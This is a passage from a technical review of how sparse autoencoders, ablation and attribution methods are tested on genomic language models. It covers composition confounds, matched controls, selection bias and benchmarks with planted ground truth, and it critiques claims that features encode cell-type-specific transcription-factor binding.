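The last column shows the result of correcting for this by drawing background windows so that 70% of them are GC-rich too. The feature is then active in 45% of both groups, so the enrichment disappears. A real motif feature would remain enriched. If it were active in 60% of windows with the motif and 10% of windows without it, whatever their GC content, the ratio would be six before and after matching.

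Sorting windows into only two classes of GC content is too coarse for real use, because GC-rich windows with a motif may still have a higher GC content than GC-rich windows without one. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026), a study of attribution scores in HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2, sorts windows of 512 bases into bins of GC content 0.02 wide, or about ten bases, and draws background windows until each bin holds as many as it does in the bound set. It notes that the standard advice to match GC content doesn't specify a rule, and that a procedure that silently returns a smaller or differently distributed background will change the results. Ali's abstract doesn't specify a rule either, so we can't tell from it how much confounding the matching removes.

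Two windows with equal GC content can still differ in other ways, such as how often a C is directly followed by a G. That pair is rare in most of the human genome but common near the starts of many genes. A feature that tracks the pair could therefore still look like a detector for any factor that binds near gene starts, even after GC matching.

Repeats cause a similar problem. Transposable elements are stretches of DNA that have copied themselves around the genome, and the largest human family, Alu, has over a million copies of roughly 300 bases each. If the ancestor of a family contained something close to a CTCF motif, many of its descendants still do. A feature that recognizes the family will then be active at thousands of motif matches, although it may be responding to the bases around them. The Borzoi study, *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models*,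 found SAE features for transposable elements as well as for motifs.

Matching background windows on GC content doesn't solve this, because the matched windows usually come from outside the repeat family. A better comparison uses copies of the same element, some with the motif intact and some with it destroyed by mutations. Discarding all repeats would be simpler, but it would also remove some of the binding sites the feature is supposed to represent, because some factors bind inside repeats.

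### Bound and unbound copies of the motif

A feature that passes a test with matched controls may respond to a motif, but to connect the feature to binding, the researcher still has to compare bound and unbound sites of equal affinity.

How hard this is depends on the factor. Ali tested CTCF, GATA1 and REST. GATA1, which controls red blood cell development, binds preferentially to a pattern of about six bases, four fixed and two with two options each. This pattern occurs by chance once in 1,024 positions on each strand of DNA, or about six million times in the human genome. ChIP-seq experiments typically find GATA1 at thousands or tens of thousands of places, so nearly every copy of the pattern is unbound. REST, which silences neuronal genes in non-neuronal tissues, has a motif of about 21 bases. Such a long pattern rarely occurs by chance, so a strong match is a much better guide to binding.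 A feature that detected only the motif would therefore look like a good binding feature for REST and a poor one for GATA1.

Composition is also a problem in the comparison between bound and unbound sites. Bound sites tend to lie in active regulatory regions, and many of these, especially near gene starts, are richer in G and C than the rest of the genome. Matching motif windows to background windows doesn't remove this difference, so bound and unbound windows also have to be matched to each other. Ali calls the protocol "composition-matched" and "binding-resolved", but the important question is whether the bound and unbound sites are matched to each other for composition.

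If a feature still separates the two groups after that, it carries information beyond the motif's strength and the GC content, most likely about nearby motifs for partner proteins. This would support an encoding claim about sequence that favours binding.

### Removing a feature while the model runs

Ablation works on the activation vector $h$ at the layer where the SAE was trained. Each feature $i$ adds its activation $z_i$ times its dictionary direction $d_i$ to the SAE's reconstruction. To ablate a set $S$ of features, one subtracts these contributions and lets the rest of the network continue from the result, as in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026):

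$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{i \in S} z_i\, d_i$$

For a single feature, the sum has one term. Another way to remove the feature is to set $z_i$ to zero and replace $h$ with the SAE's reconstruction. But the reconstruction is imperfect, so the output would change even if no feature were removed, and the result should be compared with the output from the full reconstruction instead of the original output. Subtraction avoids this problem because whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in $\tilde{h}$.

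The next step is to compare the model's predictions before and after. Ali measures the shift in the model's own predictive distribution, which for a genomic language model means the probabilities it gives to each possible piece of DNA at a position. A common measure of such a shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde{p}) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{\tilde{p}(x)}$$

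Here $p$ is the original distribution, $\tilde{p}$ is the distribution after ablation, and $x$ runs over the possible pieces. If ablation doesn't change the distribution, the divergence is zero. Suppose a model that predicts single bases gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and ablation changes them to 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The divergence is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3\ln(0.1/0.2) \approx 0.18$.

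The divergence doesn't show whether ablation made the prediction better or worse. If ablation had instead changed the probabilities to 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03, the divergence would also be about 0.18. But if the first base is the correct one, the original ablation makes the prediction worse, while this one improves it. To find out whether a feature helps the model, researchers therefore also have to measure the probability of the correct base.

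The measured effect of an ablation also depends on which positions are measured. A model trained to fill in hidden DNA can copy a base that it can see, so ablating a feature may have little effect there even if the model relies on it elsewhere. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) ablated parts of DNABERT-2's own layers instead of SAE features. It avoided the copying problem by hiding 15% of the tokens in 256 windows of 600 bases, and it used the same 4,453 hidden tokens for every ablation. If the tokens had changed each time, part of the measured shift would have come from that change.

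The size of the shift also depends heavily on how active the feature was. For small changes,

$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, z_i^2\; d_i^{\top} G\, d_i$$

where the matrix $G$ describes how sensitive the output is to changes in $h$. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tested a formula of this kind in Pythia-410M, a small language model. Over 303 ablations, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured divergence. The activation alone reached 0.896, without any information about what the rest of the network does with the feature.

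It is easy to overestimate what an ablation shows about binding. Suppose a researcher picks a feature because it is twice as active at bound sites as at unbound ones. If the output is equally sensitive at both kinds of site, removing the feature will shift the predictions about four times as much at the bound sites. This shows that the model's output depends on the feature's direction. But the larger shift at bound sites is just the square of the original difference in activity, so it isn't independent evidence about binding. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing bound and unbound sites where the feature is equally active. They can also check which predictions get worse, since ablating a CTCF feature should mainly affect predictions of the bases in the motif and of the surrounding bases that distinguish bound sites.

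Ablation also can't make up for poor matching, because a feature that tracks base composition may well affect the output. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, found that the output of genomic language models is very sensitive to composition. They took artificial *E. coli* promoters (the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to copy a gene), kept the motifs fixed, and raised the share of A and T in the rest of the sequence from 30% to 80%. HyenaDNA, Caduceus and a version of Evo 2 gave the whole sequence a higher probability as the AT share rose, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Removing a feature that represents GC content is therefore likely to shift these models' predictions, and the feature would pass an ablation test as a "TF feature" if nobody had screened it out.

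Cheng and Zhang also tested whether models can detect when a regulatory element is in the wrong place. An AT-rich element upstream of a weakened promoter can restore the promoter's activity, but only in the right position. They moved the element without changing the sequence's composition. Five models, including the Nucleotide Transformer, ranked the working version above the altered one in only 40% to 52% of cases, which is about chance. A simple scoring rule based on motifs and the distances between them did so in 92%.

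These results are weaker evidence against the models' handling of human DNA than they appear. Only 50 sequences had a misplaced element, so the Nucleotide Transformer's 40% is within the range of chance. Caduceus was trained only on the human genome, according to the overview of models in *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025), so it could not have learned how bacterial promoters work. The sensitivity to composition is more relevant to ablation, and it appeared in all three models that Cheng and Zhang report for that experiment.

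### Seven to fourteen of fifteen features

Ali tested 15 features in each condition, and between 7 and 14 of them passed as causally validated binding features. If the conditions are the six combinations of three factors and two models, there were 90 tests in total, and between 49 and 77 passed.

Chance can't explain this, because 7 or more successes out of 15 would occur only about four times in a million if the tests were independent and each had a 5% risk of a false positive. But the individual success rates are imprecise. A result of 7 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate between 21% and 73%, and 14 out of 15 with a rate between 68% and nearly 100%. The range from 7 to 14 is therefore weak evidence about which factor or model gives the best features.

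The count also depends on the threshold for passing. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), a study of language models, gives an explicit rule. For each layer, it used a rank test to check whether ablating the chosen features lowered the score of their target word more than ablating matched controls did, and corrected the results for 208 such tests. Ali's abstract gives the count but not the threshold. A threshold should include a minimum effect size as well as a significance level, because with enough windows even a negligible shift becomes statistically significant.

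The abstract also omits how the 15 features were selected, which matters even more. The dictionaries contain thousands of candidates, and if the 15 are those most strongly associated with binding, the success rate applies to the best candidates and not to motif features in general. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, measured the effect of such a choice. He ablated features of Geneformer and scGPT and checked whether the features that changed downstream shared a biological annotation with the ablated one. They did in 50.9% to 68.5% of cases when he picked features with annotations, but only in 21.5% to 26.3% when he picked features at random. Selection more than doubled the rate, but the effect was real, since even the lower figures were at least 2.5 times what he expected by chance.

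Testing features on the sequences used to select them makes this worse, as with the HyenaDNA motif matches. The Pythia study avoided this by choosing its features on 18 groups of texts and ablating them on 18 others. In genomics, the equivalent is to choose features on some chromosomes and test them on the rest. Copies of the same repeat can still appear in both sets, so the researcher has to deal with repeats here as well.

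One factor has up to 14 binding features in a single model, which is also a little odd. One explanation is that the SAE breaks one concept into several fragments, which Nagai and colleagues call feature splitting. One CTCF feature might respond to a particular version of the motif and another to the motif near a gene start. In that case, the 14 successes wouldn't be 14 separate discoveries. Splitting also makes single ablations harder to interpret, because the remaining fragments may make up for the missing one. *Structure is not mechanism* measures this by taking the damage from removing two components together and subtracting the damage from removing each alone. The difference is large when either component can stand in for the other, like the two copies of a motif in the earlier example.

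Neither of Ali's two negative controls gave a detectable signal. One of them, scrambling the labels, checks the search procedure. If one searches thousands of features for a difference between "bound" and "unbound" sites, some will show a difference by chance, even when the labels are meaningless. The lack of a signal with scrambled labels means that the search doesn't produce binding features out of noise.

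But scrambling the labels can't detect a composition confound. In the invented GC example, now with bound and unbound sites in place of motif and background windows, scrambling makes both groups 50% GC-rich, and the feature is active in 35% of each. The false signal disappears, just as a true one would. A stricter control would swap labels only between sites of similar GC content. The "bound" group would then still be 70% GC-rich and the other 30%, the feature would still be active in 45% and 25% of them, and the researcher would see that composition alone produces the difference.

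Random features can also be too easy a comparison because they are usually inactive. In an SAE with 8,192 features of which 32 are active at a time, a randomly chosen feature has a 0.4% chance of being active at a given position. Ablating an inactive feature subtracts zero, so it has no effect. A fair control has to be active on the same sequences as the feature being tested, and about as strongly. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) did part of this in language models by pairing each feature with another that was active on the same text and had a direction vector of nearly the same length. Removing the features of interest gave median KL divergences between 0.02 and 0.38, compared with 0.0001 to 0.005 for their partners. If ablating Ali's binding features also had larger effects than ablating controls matched in this way, the claim that the model uses those features would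 be much stronger.

An SAE retrained from a different random start can learn a different dictionary. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) trained 15 dictionaries on a model of galaxy images and ran the same causal test on each. All of them beat a random control, but their results differed from one another by more than the effect being measured, and how well a dictionary reconstructed the activations didn't predict its result on the test. Similar results for three factors and two models are good evidence that the method works more than once, but they don't show that a second SAE trained on the same model would learn the same features.

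### What "cell-type-specific" can mean when the input is only DNA

Ali concludes that the features represent cell-type-specific binding. But neither model takes a cell type as input, so a feature has the same value at a given site in every cell type. If CTCF binds a site in six of ten cell types, the feature mispredicts binding there in at least four.

The phrase could just describe the labels, which come from experiments on particular cells. GATA1 binding is specific to certain cell types because most cells make little or no GATA1. A feature that detected good GATA1 sites would match data from blood cells but not data from liver cells, where the same sites are empty, and that difference would be due to the cells rather than the model.

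*Deep and Probabilistic Models for Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (2026) argues that binding specificity is ultimately encoded in the sequences of the transcription factor and the regulatory DNA. CTCF sites occupied only in blood cells may lie near motifs for blood factors such as GATA1, and sites occupied only in liver cells near motifs for liver factors. A model whose only input is DNA could represent this difference. To test whether it does, one would match blood-only and liver-only sites for motif strength and composition, then check whether the feature separates them. The control would scramble the cell types and leave the binding labels unchanged. Comparing bound and unbound sites in one cell type can't show whether the feature represents this difference, however well the sites are matched.

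A model needs some information about a new cell type to predict binding or activity in it. Javed et al. (2025) developed EpiBERT for this reason in *A multi-modal transformer for cell type-agnostic regulatory predictions*. EpiBERT takes a DNA sequence and a measurement of which parts of that DNA are open in a given cell type, and learns by predicting hidden parts of that measurement. The same DNA sequence can therefore produce different activations in blood and liver, which is a minimum requirement for representing a cell-type-specific state.

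### Interventions on other genomic models

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* used SAEs and ablation to test whether EpiBERT distinguishes cell lines, which grow in a dish, from tissue taken from a body. The distinction matters because such models learn mostly from cell lines but researchers often apply them to tissue, as noted in another version of the study, *What Does a Chromatin Foundation Model Know About a Petri Dish?*. The data were six matched samples from the blood, liver and lymph lineages, measured with ATAC-seq, an assay that finds open DNA. For each feature, the researchers calculated a t-statistic, the difference in its activation between dish and body relative to the scatter. They found 57 significant features in an early layer and 215 in a late one.

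A third version, *Auditing a Multi-Modal Chromatin Foundation Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, reports that ablating the selected features had a large effect, with a Cohen's d of 1.79. The averages of the two groups of measurements were therefore 1.79 standard deviations apart, but because this is relative to the scatter, it doesn't show how much the predictions themselves changed. Steering gives a more concrete figure. Shifting EpiBERT's activations along the direction from one context to the other closed 11.2% of the gap in its predictions, 4.5 times as much as random directions, which therefore closed about 2.5%. The direction influences the output in the expected way, but nearly nine tenths of the difference between dish and body remained.

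The t-statistics may overstate the evidence for the features. If they count thousands of stretches of the genome as separate observations, almost any consistent difference between two samples will be significant, even though there were only six samples. Cell lines and tissues also differ in ways that have little to do with growing in a dish. Tissue contains a mixture of cell types, and many cell lines come from tumours with extra copies of some chromosomes, which raises the signal on those chromosomes. The samples may also differ in how many DNA fragments were sequenced. Each of these differences could be a confounder, as GC content is for motifs, and ablation wouldn't reveal the problem because they would help a model predict accessibility.

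The features were also enriched for the motifs of factors that define each lineage, such as HNF4A in liver and SPI1 in blood, which makes a purely technical explanation less likely. However, we would expect the same enrichment in features that distinguish liver from blood, so it doesn't establish that these features distinguish cells grown in a dish from cells in the body.

*Hidden State Genomics* also studied the Nucleotide Transformer, but tested a different kind of concept, the binding of cisplatin. Cisplatin is a chemotherapy drug that attaches to DNA, mostly where two G's are next to each other. The researchers built one graph for DNA that binds the drug and another for DNA that doesn't, each linking sequences to the SAE features active on them. They ranked the features by PageRank, Google's measure of web page importance, and changed the top-ranked ones through the SAE's decoder. They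 then checked the results with a separate neural network trained to recognize cisplatin binding.

Features that suppress the binding signal could eliminate the prediction by themselves, while features associated with binding shifted it step by step, depending on how many other binding features were present. The stepwise shift is plausible for a drug whose binding depends on many short pieces of sequence. The elimination is harder to interpret, because the classifier could also fail if the intervention pushed the activations far from anything it had seen. Changing unrelated features by the same amount would help test that explanation. If the measured output is that of the added classifier, the result is a use claim about the classifier and only an encoding claim about the Nucleotide Transformer.

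Cisplatin also shows that composition matching can remove too much. GC content is a confound to remove when testing CTCF, but cisplatin binds in large part because of pairs of G's, so a background with equally many of them would remove much of the real signal. Whether a sequence property is a confound depends on the biological mechanism, so no general matching rule can determine this in advance. *Hidden State Genomics* found the model better suited to such local, physical interactions than to gene regulation, which makes sense because regulation depends on distant DNA and on the state of the cell.

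*Decode-gLM* reports the most specific of these interventions. It increased a Nucleotide Transformer feature associated with antibiotic resistance while the model was predicting the gene for 16S rRNA, part of the machinery bacteria use to make proteins. This steered the model towards A1408G, a change from A to G at position 1408 that makes bacteria resistant to aminoglycosides, a group of antibiotics. A KL divergence would only have shown that some predictions changed, whereas this experiment had a single correct answer that microbiologists already knew. The result covers only one mutation in one gene, and it would be more convincing if the intervention left the gene's other positions mostly unchanged and if equally strong interventions on other features didn't produce A1408G.

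## Do the tools recover structure that is known to be there?

Most of the tests described so far use an attribution method or an SAE to find out what a model has learned, on the assumption that the tool works. This is hard to check on a real genomic model, because nobody has a list of what the model contains. Researchers can instead build data or a model with a known structure and measure how much of it the tool finds. They can also apply the tool to a model that could not have learned the structure and see how much worse the tool does, as Lindsey and colleagues did with untrained copies of the Nucleotide Transformer.

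### Planted variants in a model of human height

In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) planted known effects in data from UK Biobank, a medical database of about 500,000 people. They trained networks to predict height, adjusted for age and sex, from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 of these people. A variant is a position in the genome where people differ, and the network's input for each variant is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of the rarer version that a person carries. These networks don't read DNA sequence, so they can't learn motifs, but researchers use several of the same attribution methods on sequence models.

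Reynolds and Pan added 400 artificial variants, 100 of each of four types. With an additive variant, each copy shifts height by the same amount. A dominant variant has its full effect with one copy, and a recessive one needs two. Epistatic variants come in pairs and matter only in combination. To make an additive variant, they mixed each person's standardized height $y$ with random noise $e$,

$$z = \rho\, y + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; e$$

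and used thresholds to turn $z$ into 0, 1 or 2 copies at realistic frequencies. The target correlations with height lay between 0.018 and 0.070. The table shows recall, the share of planted variants that each method ranked in its top 1%.

| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Epistatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (the plain gradient) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
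| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Linear regression on one variant at a time | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SmoothGrad averages the scores over many noisy copies of the input, and Gradient SHAP averages gradients over sampled references. Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT did almost exactly as well as integrated gradients, with and without SmoothGrad.

Perfect recall was easy to achieve for the additive variants. With about 264,000 people in the training data, even a correlation of 0.018 is nine standard errors from zero, so ordinary regression found all of these variants too. The dominant variants are a more informative test. Integrated gradients missed most of them, but the same method with SmoothGrad found nearly all of them in the same network. The network had therefore learned them, and the misses were due to the attribution method.

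The choice of reference probably explains this. Reynolds and Pan used the most common genotype at each position, and integrated gradients multiplies its score by the difference from the reference, so anyone with the common genotype contributes zero. Only 10% to 14% of people carried a planted dominant variant. Saliency doesn't multiply by this difference, and SmoothGrad's noise makes the difference nonzero for everyone. If this is right, integrated gradients partly ranked the variants by how common they were.

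Recall for epistatic variants was about 0.20 for every attribution method, while regression found none of them. Since the attribution methods differ so much elsewhere, their similar recall here may mean that the network didn't learn most of the pairs, in which case no accurate attribution method could find them. Recall of effects planted in the data can't distinguish a poor method from a model that never learned the effect. One could test whether the network learned each planted pair by shuffling the pair's values between people and checking whether the network's predictions get worse.

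For precision, Reynolds and Pan trained another network with one decoy for every real variant. They made the decoys by shuffling genotypes between people, which preserves each variant's frequency but breaks its connection with height. If irrelevant real variants rank as high as decoys do, the number of decoys near the top is an estimate of the number of false positives there:

$$\text{precision} = 1 - \frac{\text{decoys in the top } K}{\text{real variants in the top } K}$$

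In the top 1%, precision was 0.92 for saliency and 0.77 for integrated gradients (0.85 with SmoothGrad). In the top 20%, it fell to 0.36 and 0.24. However, these figures measure association with height, not causation. Shuffling a variant breaks its link to height even if the link comes from confounding, for example because the variant is more common in a region where people are taller for other reasons. Such a variant would outrank its decoy and count as a success. Ali's scrambled labels had the same weakness.

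### Simulated activations with a known dictionary

Researchers can build in a known structure more directly for an SAE, because they can invent the features and generate the activations from them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each simulated activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, with varying weights. They trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features, and then compared every true direction with the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary.

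When all the features were equally common, three of the four types recovered almost none of them, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. For one of the three, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with anything in the dictionary. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the task was solvable. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on the number of active features in each sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

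A short calculation shows how an SAE can explain so much variance with the wrong directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match to any given vector has a cosine of about 0.34, so it accounts for $0.34^2 \approx 12\%$ of the vector's squared length. If one subtracts that part and repeats the search on the remainder, only about $0.88^{20} \approx 8\%$ is left after 20 steps. A dictionary unrelated to the true features could therefore explain about 90% of the variance, although an SAE's encoder, which selects features less accurately than this search, might explain less.

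In a second simulation, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used makes this gap between variance and recovery less surprising. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, while a third of the features appear in fewer than one sample in 10,000. SAEs are trained to minimize reconstruction error, and learning such rare features barely reduces it. The failure with equally common features is better evidence against the three types, since rarity can't explain it.

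Rare features matter in genomics. Yin and colleagues counted roughly 116,000 sequences in the genome that CTCF can recognize, or one per 27,000 or so bases, and many factors have far fewer sites. In the second simulation, the three weaker types mostly recovered features that appeared in at least one sample in 40. That threshold won't carry over exactly to a genomic model, but the lack of an SAE feature for a factor is only weak evidence that the model doesn't encode it.

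### Features without effects, and effects without a concept

Tests on invented languages go a step further, because a real network must first learn the structure that the SAE is meant to recover. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on three such languages: matched brackets of two kinds, arithmetic expressions with the operator in front, and a fragment of English grammar. More than 99% of the strings each transformer generated were valid. The researchers then trained SAEs on the output of each transformer's first layer.

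The SAEs found features that correspond to the rules of the languages. One was active on adjectives. In the arithmetic language, another was active exactly when the string needed one more expression to be complete. To write valid strings, a model has to somehow track how many expressions are still needed, so the feature looked like part of the model's counter.

Menon and colleagues tested this by fixing the feature at its largest observed value, at zero, or at the negative of the largest value while the model completed a string. In the examples they give, the model still wrote the correct number of expressions every time, whether four or eight were missing. Changing the adjective feature also had almost no visible effect. Perhaps other features carried the same information, or the second layer counted again from the original symbols. Either way, the feature correlated closely with a quantity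 the model needs, but the model's output didn't depend on it. The evidence therefore supports an encoding claim but not a use claim, in a case where the researchers knew the rules.

The SAEs were also very sensitive to technical choices. For the arithmetic language, Menon and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured what percentage of the resulting strings were valid. With top-k SAEs, the average ranged from 0% to 99.9%, depending only on how they normalized the data.

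They then tried to train SAEs to find features with effects. The new loss takes the SAE activations $l_1$ and $l_2$ of two similar tokens in a string, mixes them in a random proportion $\lambda$, and requires the output of the rest of the model, $g$, to be the same mixture of the two original outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{caus} = \big\lVert\, g\big(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda) l_2\big) - \big[\lambda\, g(l_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(l_2)\big] \big\rVert^2$$

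This partly worked. Raising the new adjective feature made nouns more likely, as the grammar requires, though the sentences quickly became ungrammatical. But the loss is zero only if $g$ behaves linearly, so it favours features whose effect doesn't depend on context. The new SAEs found features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, each of which has the same possible successors wherever it appears in this grammar. They found none for nouns, whose successors depend on their position, or for the brackets or the arithmetic. An SAE trained with a similar loss on a genomic model could miss a factor that acts only next to a partner.

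An intervention can also mislead in the opposite direction, by showing a clear effect where there is no matching concept. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers designed this chip, so its workings are fully known. Jonas and Kording disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three video games still started. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*. These transistors carry out basic operations, such as parts of an addition, that the other games happened not to need at that point, yet by the logic of ablation they would be "Donkey Kong transistors".

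The ablation correctly showed that the game depended on the transistor. Naming the transistor after that game would be a mistake, because the researchers compared only three behaviours. Similarly, if ablating a feature of a genomic model changes its predictions at CTCF sites but not at GATA1 or REST sites, the feature could still represent something more general that only the CTCF sites in the sample happen to contain. Testing a wider range of sequences, including some without any binding site, would make this mistake less likely.

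### SAEs with frozen random parts

Nobody can plant the truth in a large model that has already been trained. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built handicapped SAEs for real language models and asked whether the usual scores would reveal the handicap. They made three versions:

- In the frozen decoder version, the decoder's directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains normally. If it scores as well as a normal SAE, the score can't be evidence that the SAE has learned the right directions.
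- In the frozen encoder version, random encoder weights determine what each feature responds to, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder train. If it does as well, the score can't be evidence that the SAE has learned what to detect.
- In the soft-frozen decoder version, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This tests whether small adjustments are enough.

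The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

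Probing picks the single feature that best predicts a labelled concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and measures its accuracy, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing changes SAE features so that the model, for example, places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success in making the intended change and success in leaving other facts alone. Korznikov and colleagues also had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict which texts would activate it. These predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

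They conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs and that current metrics can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The second conclusion is well supported, but "match" is too strong. The summary uses the best baseline for each metric (the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing), and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. Across all models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three runs per version, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is weak evidence of equality.

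How much each baseline tests also depends on the metric. Probing accuracy and the quality of descriptions depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so good scores on these two metrics are less surprising. The frozen encoder is the relevant baseline for them, and it did clearly worse, with a probing accuracy of 0.638 against 0.721 and descriptions above 70% accuracy for only about 30% of its features. Editing depends on feature directions, so the frozen decoder is more relevant there. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it fails at the intended change but leaves everything else intact. Above that level, the frozen decoder gained only a quarter as much as the trained SAE. In the other layer and the other model tested, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the metric could hardly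 have shown a difference.

The soft-frozen decoder's constraint still lets its directions move well toward true features. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$ with any given feature. But a direction made of 0.8 times its random start and 0.6 times a true feature satisfies the constraint, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$ gives it about unit length and therefore a cosine of about 0.8 with its start. Its cosine with the feature is about 0.6, thirty times the typical value. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction this constrained has practically no chance of reaching an arbitrary true feature. That is correct if "reaching" means matching it exactly, but the SAE can still learn a great deal about the feature.

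Even so, the probing results should worry anyone who labels genomic features by overlap. A frozen encoder with random weights came within about 0.08 of the trained SAE because some of the dictionary's 73,728 features will track almost any concept by accident. A baseline SAE took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so a genomic study could easily train one with a frozen encoder and report how many "CTCF features" it contains. Ali's randomly selected features don't provide this control, because they come from the same trained dictionary and nobody searched them for the best match.

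### A learned dictionary against a random one

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, reached a more favourable result. Their task was to find the same item in two systems with different notations, such as a theorem in two proof languages or a body part in mouse and human anatomy databases. A language model reads each item, and an SAE with 131,072 features turns the model's activations into a list of active features. The method then gives each feature $f$ a weight that depends on its rarity,

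$$\text{idf}_f = \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{N}{1+\text{df}(f)}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of items and $\text{df}(f)$ is the number on which the feature is active. Finally, it ranks the candidates by the cosine similarity of their weighted lists.

As a control, Yang and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with random directions and set a threshold that kept the average number of active features nearly the same (122.6 against 127.8). They report writing down a decision rule before they ran it. They would keep the paper's title if the learned dictionary was significantly better in at least 12 of 16 comparisons, and would credit the rarity weighting instead if the random one was within noise in at least 8. The learned dictionary did better in 16 of the 17 comparisons they eventually made, and in three more on biomedical databases. The score below is the average of 1 divided by the rank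 of the correct answer, so it is 1 if the correct answer always comes first.

| Task | Learned, weighted | Random, weighted | Learned, unweighted | Random, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems, Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.898 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.484 |
| Theorems, Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.661 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.156 |
| Terms, Russian to English | 0.765 | 0.542 | 0.252 | 0.448 |
| Anatomy, mouse to human | 0.886 | 0.788 | 0.801 | 0.791 |

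Fixing a rule in advance prevents researchers from moving the threshold after seeing the result. But Yang and colleagues added this control after the main results, when they already knew that their method worked, and they don't describe the rule as publicly registered. The random dictionary was also at a disadvantage because it had a single threshold for all its features, while the SAE has one for each. Of the random features, 11% were never active on the sample used to set the threshold, and the random dictionary's median number of active features was 50, far below the average. Separate thresholds would have made the comparison fairer, though they seem unlikely to close the gap between 0.898 and 0.349.

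This result is compatible with the frozen baselines. Yang and colleagues' random dictionary has no trained directions, so it most resembles the frozen encoder, which also did worse than a trained SAE in probing. The tasks also differ. Probing uses labels to pick one feature out of tens of thousands, which rewards accidental matches. Symbolic matching compares all the features at once without using correct answers to select any, so one accidental match helps little.

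In the two unweighted columns, the learned dictionary was no better than the random one on some tasks and much worse on others. One feature, described as "mathematical or programming notation", was active on 99% of tokens in ordinary text and dominated the unweighted comparisons, hiding the useful information in the learned features. Korznikov and colleagues showed that a score can also mislead in the other direction, by making random features look nearly as good as learned ones. Neither study establishes that the learned directions are the ones the model uses, because successful matching shows only that the dictionary separates concepts in a useful way.

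### Do planted truths resemble natural ones?

The planted variants in the height study were simpler than real ones because they had no correlated neighbours. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so a real causal variant usually correlates with those around it, and an attribution method may spread its score over all of them or assign it to the wrong one. Reynolds and Pan acknowledge this difference, which probably makes the recall they report too high for natural variants with equally large effects.

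The simulated SAE features were independent of one another, but binding sites for partner factors occur together. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder. That is plausible, but real features may also be less crowded than 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, which would make the task easier. They also ran the four SAE types on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features, where TopK again did best. Its average similarity to the true features was 0.64 with 20 active features, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. But TopK's advantage in simulations didn't carry over to the language model tests, where its frozen versions were also competitive.

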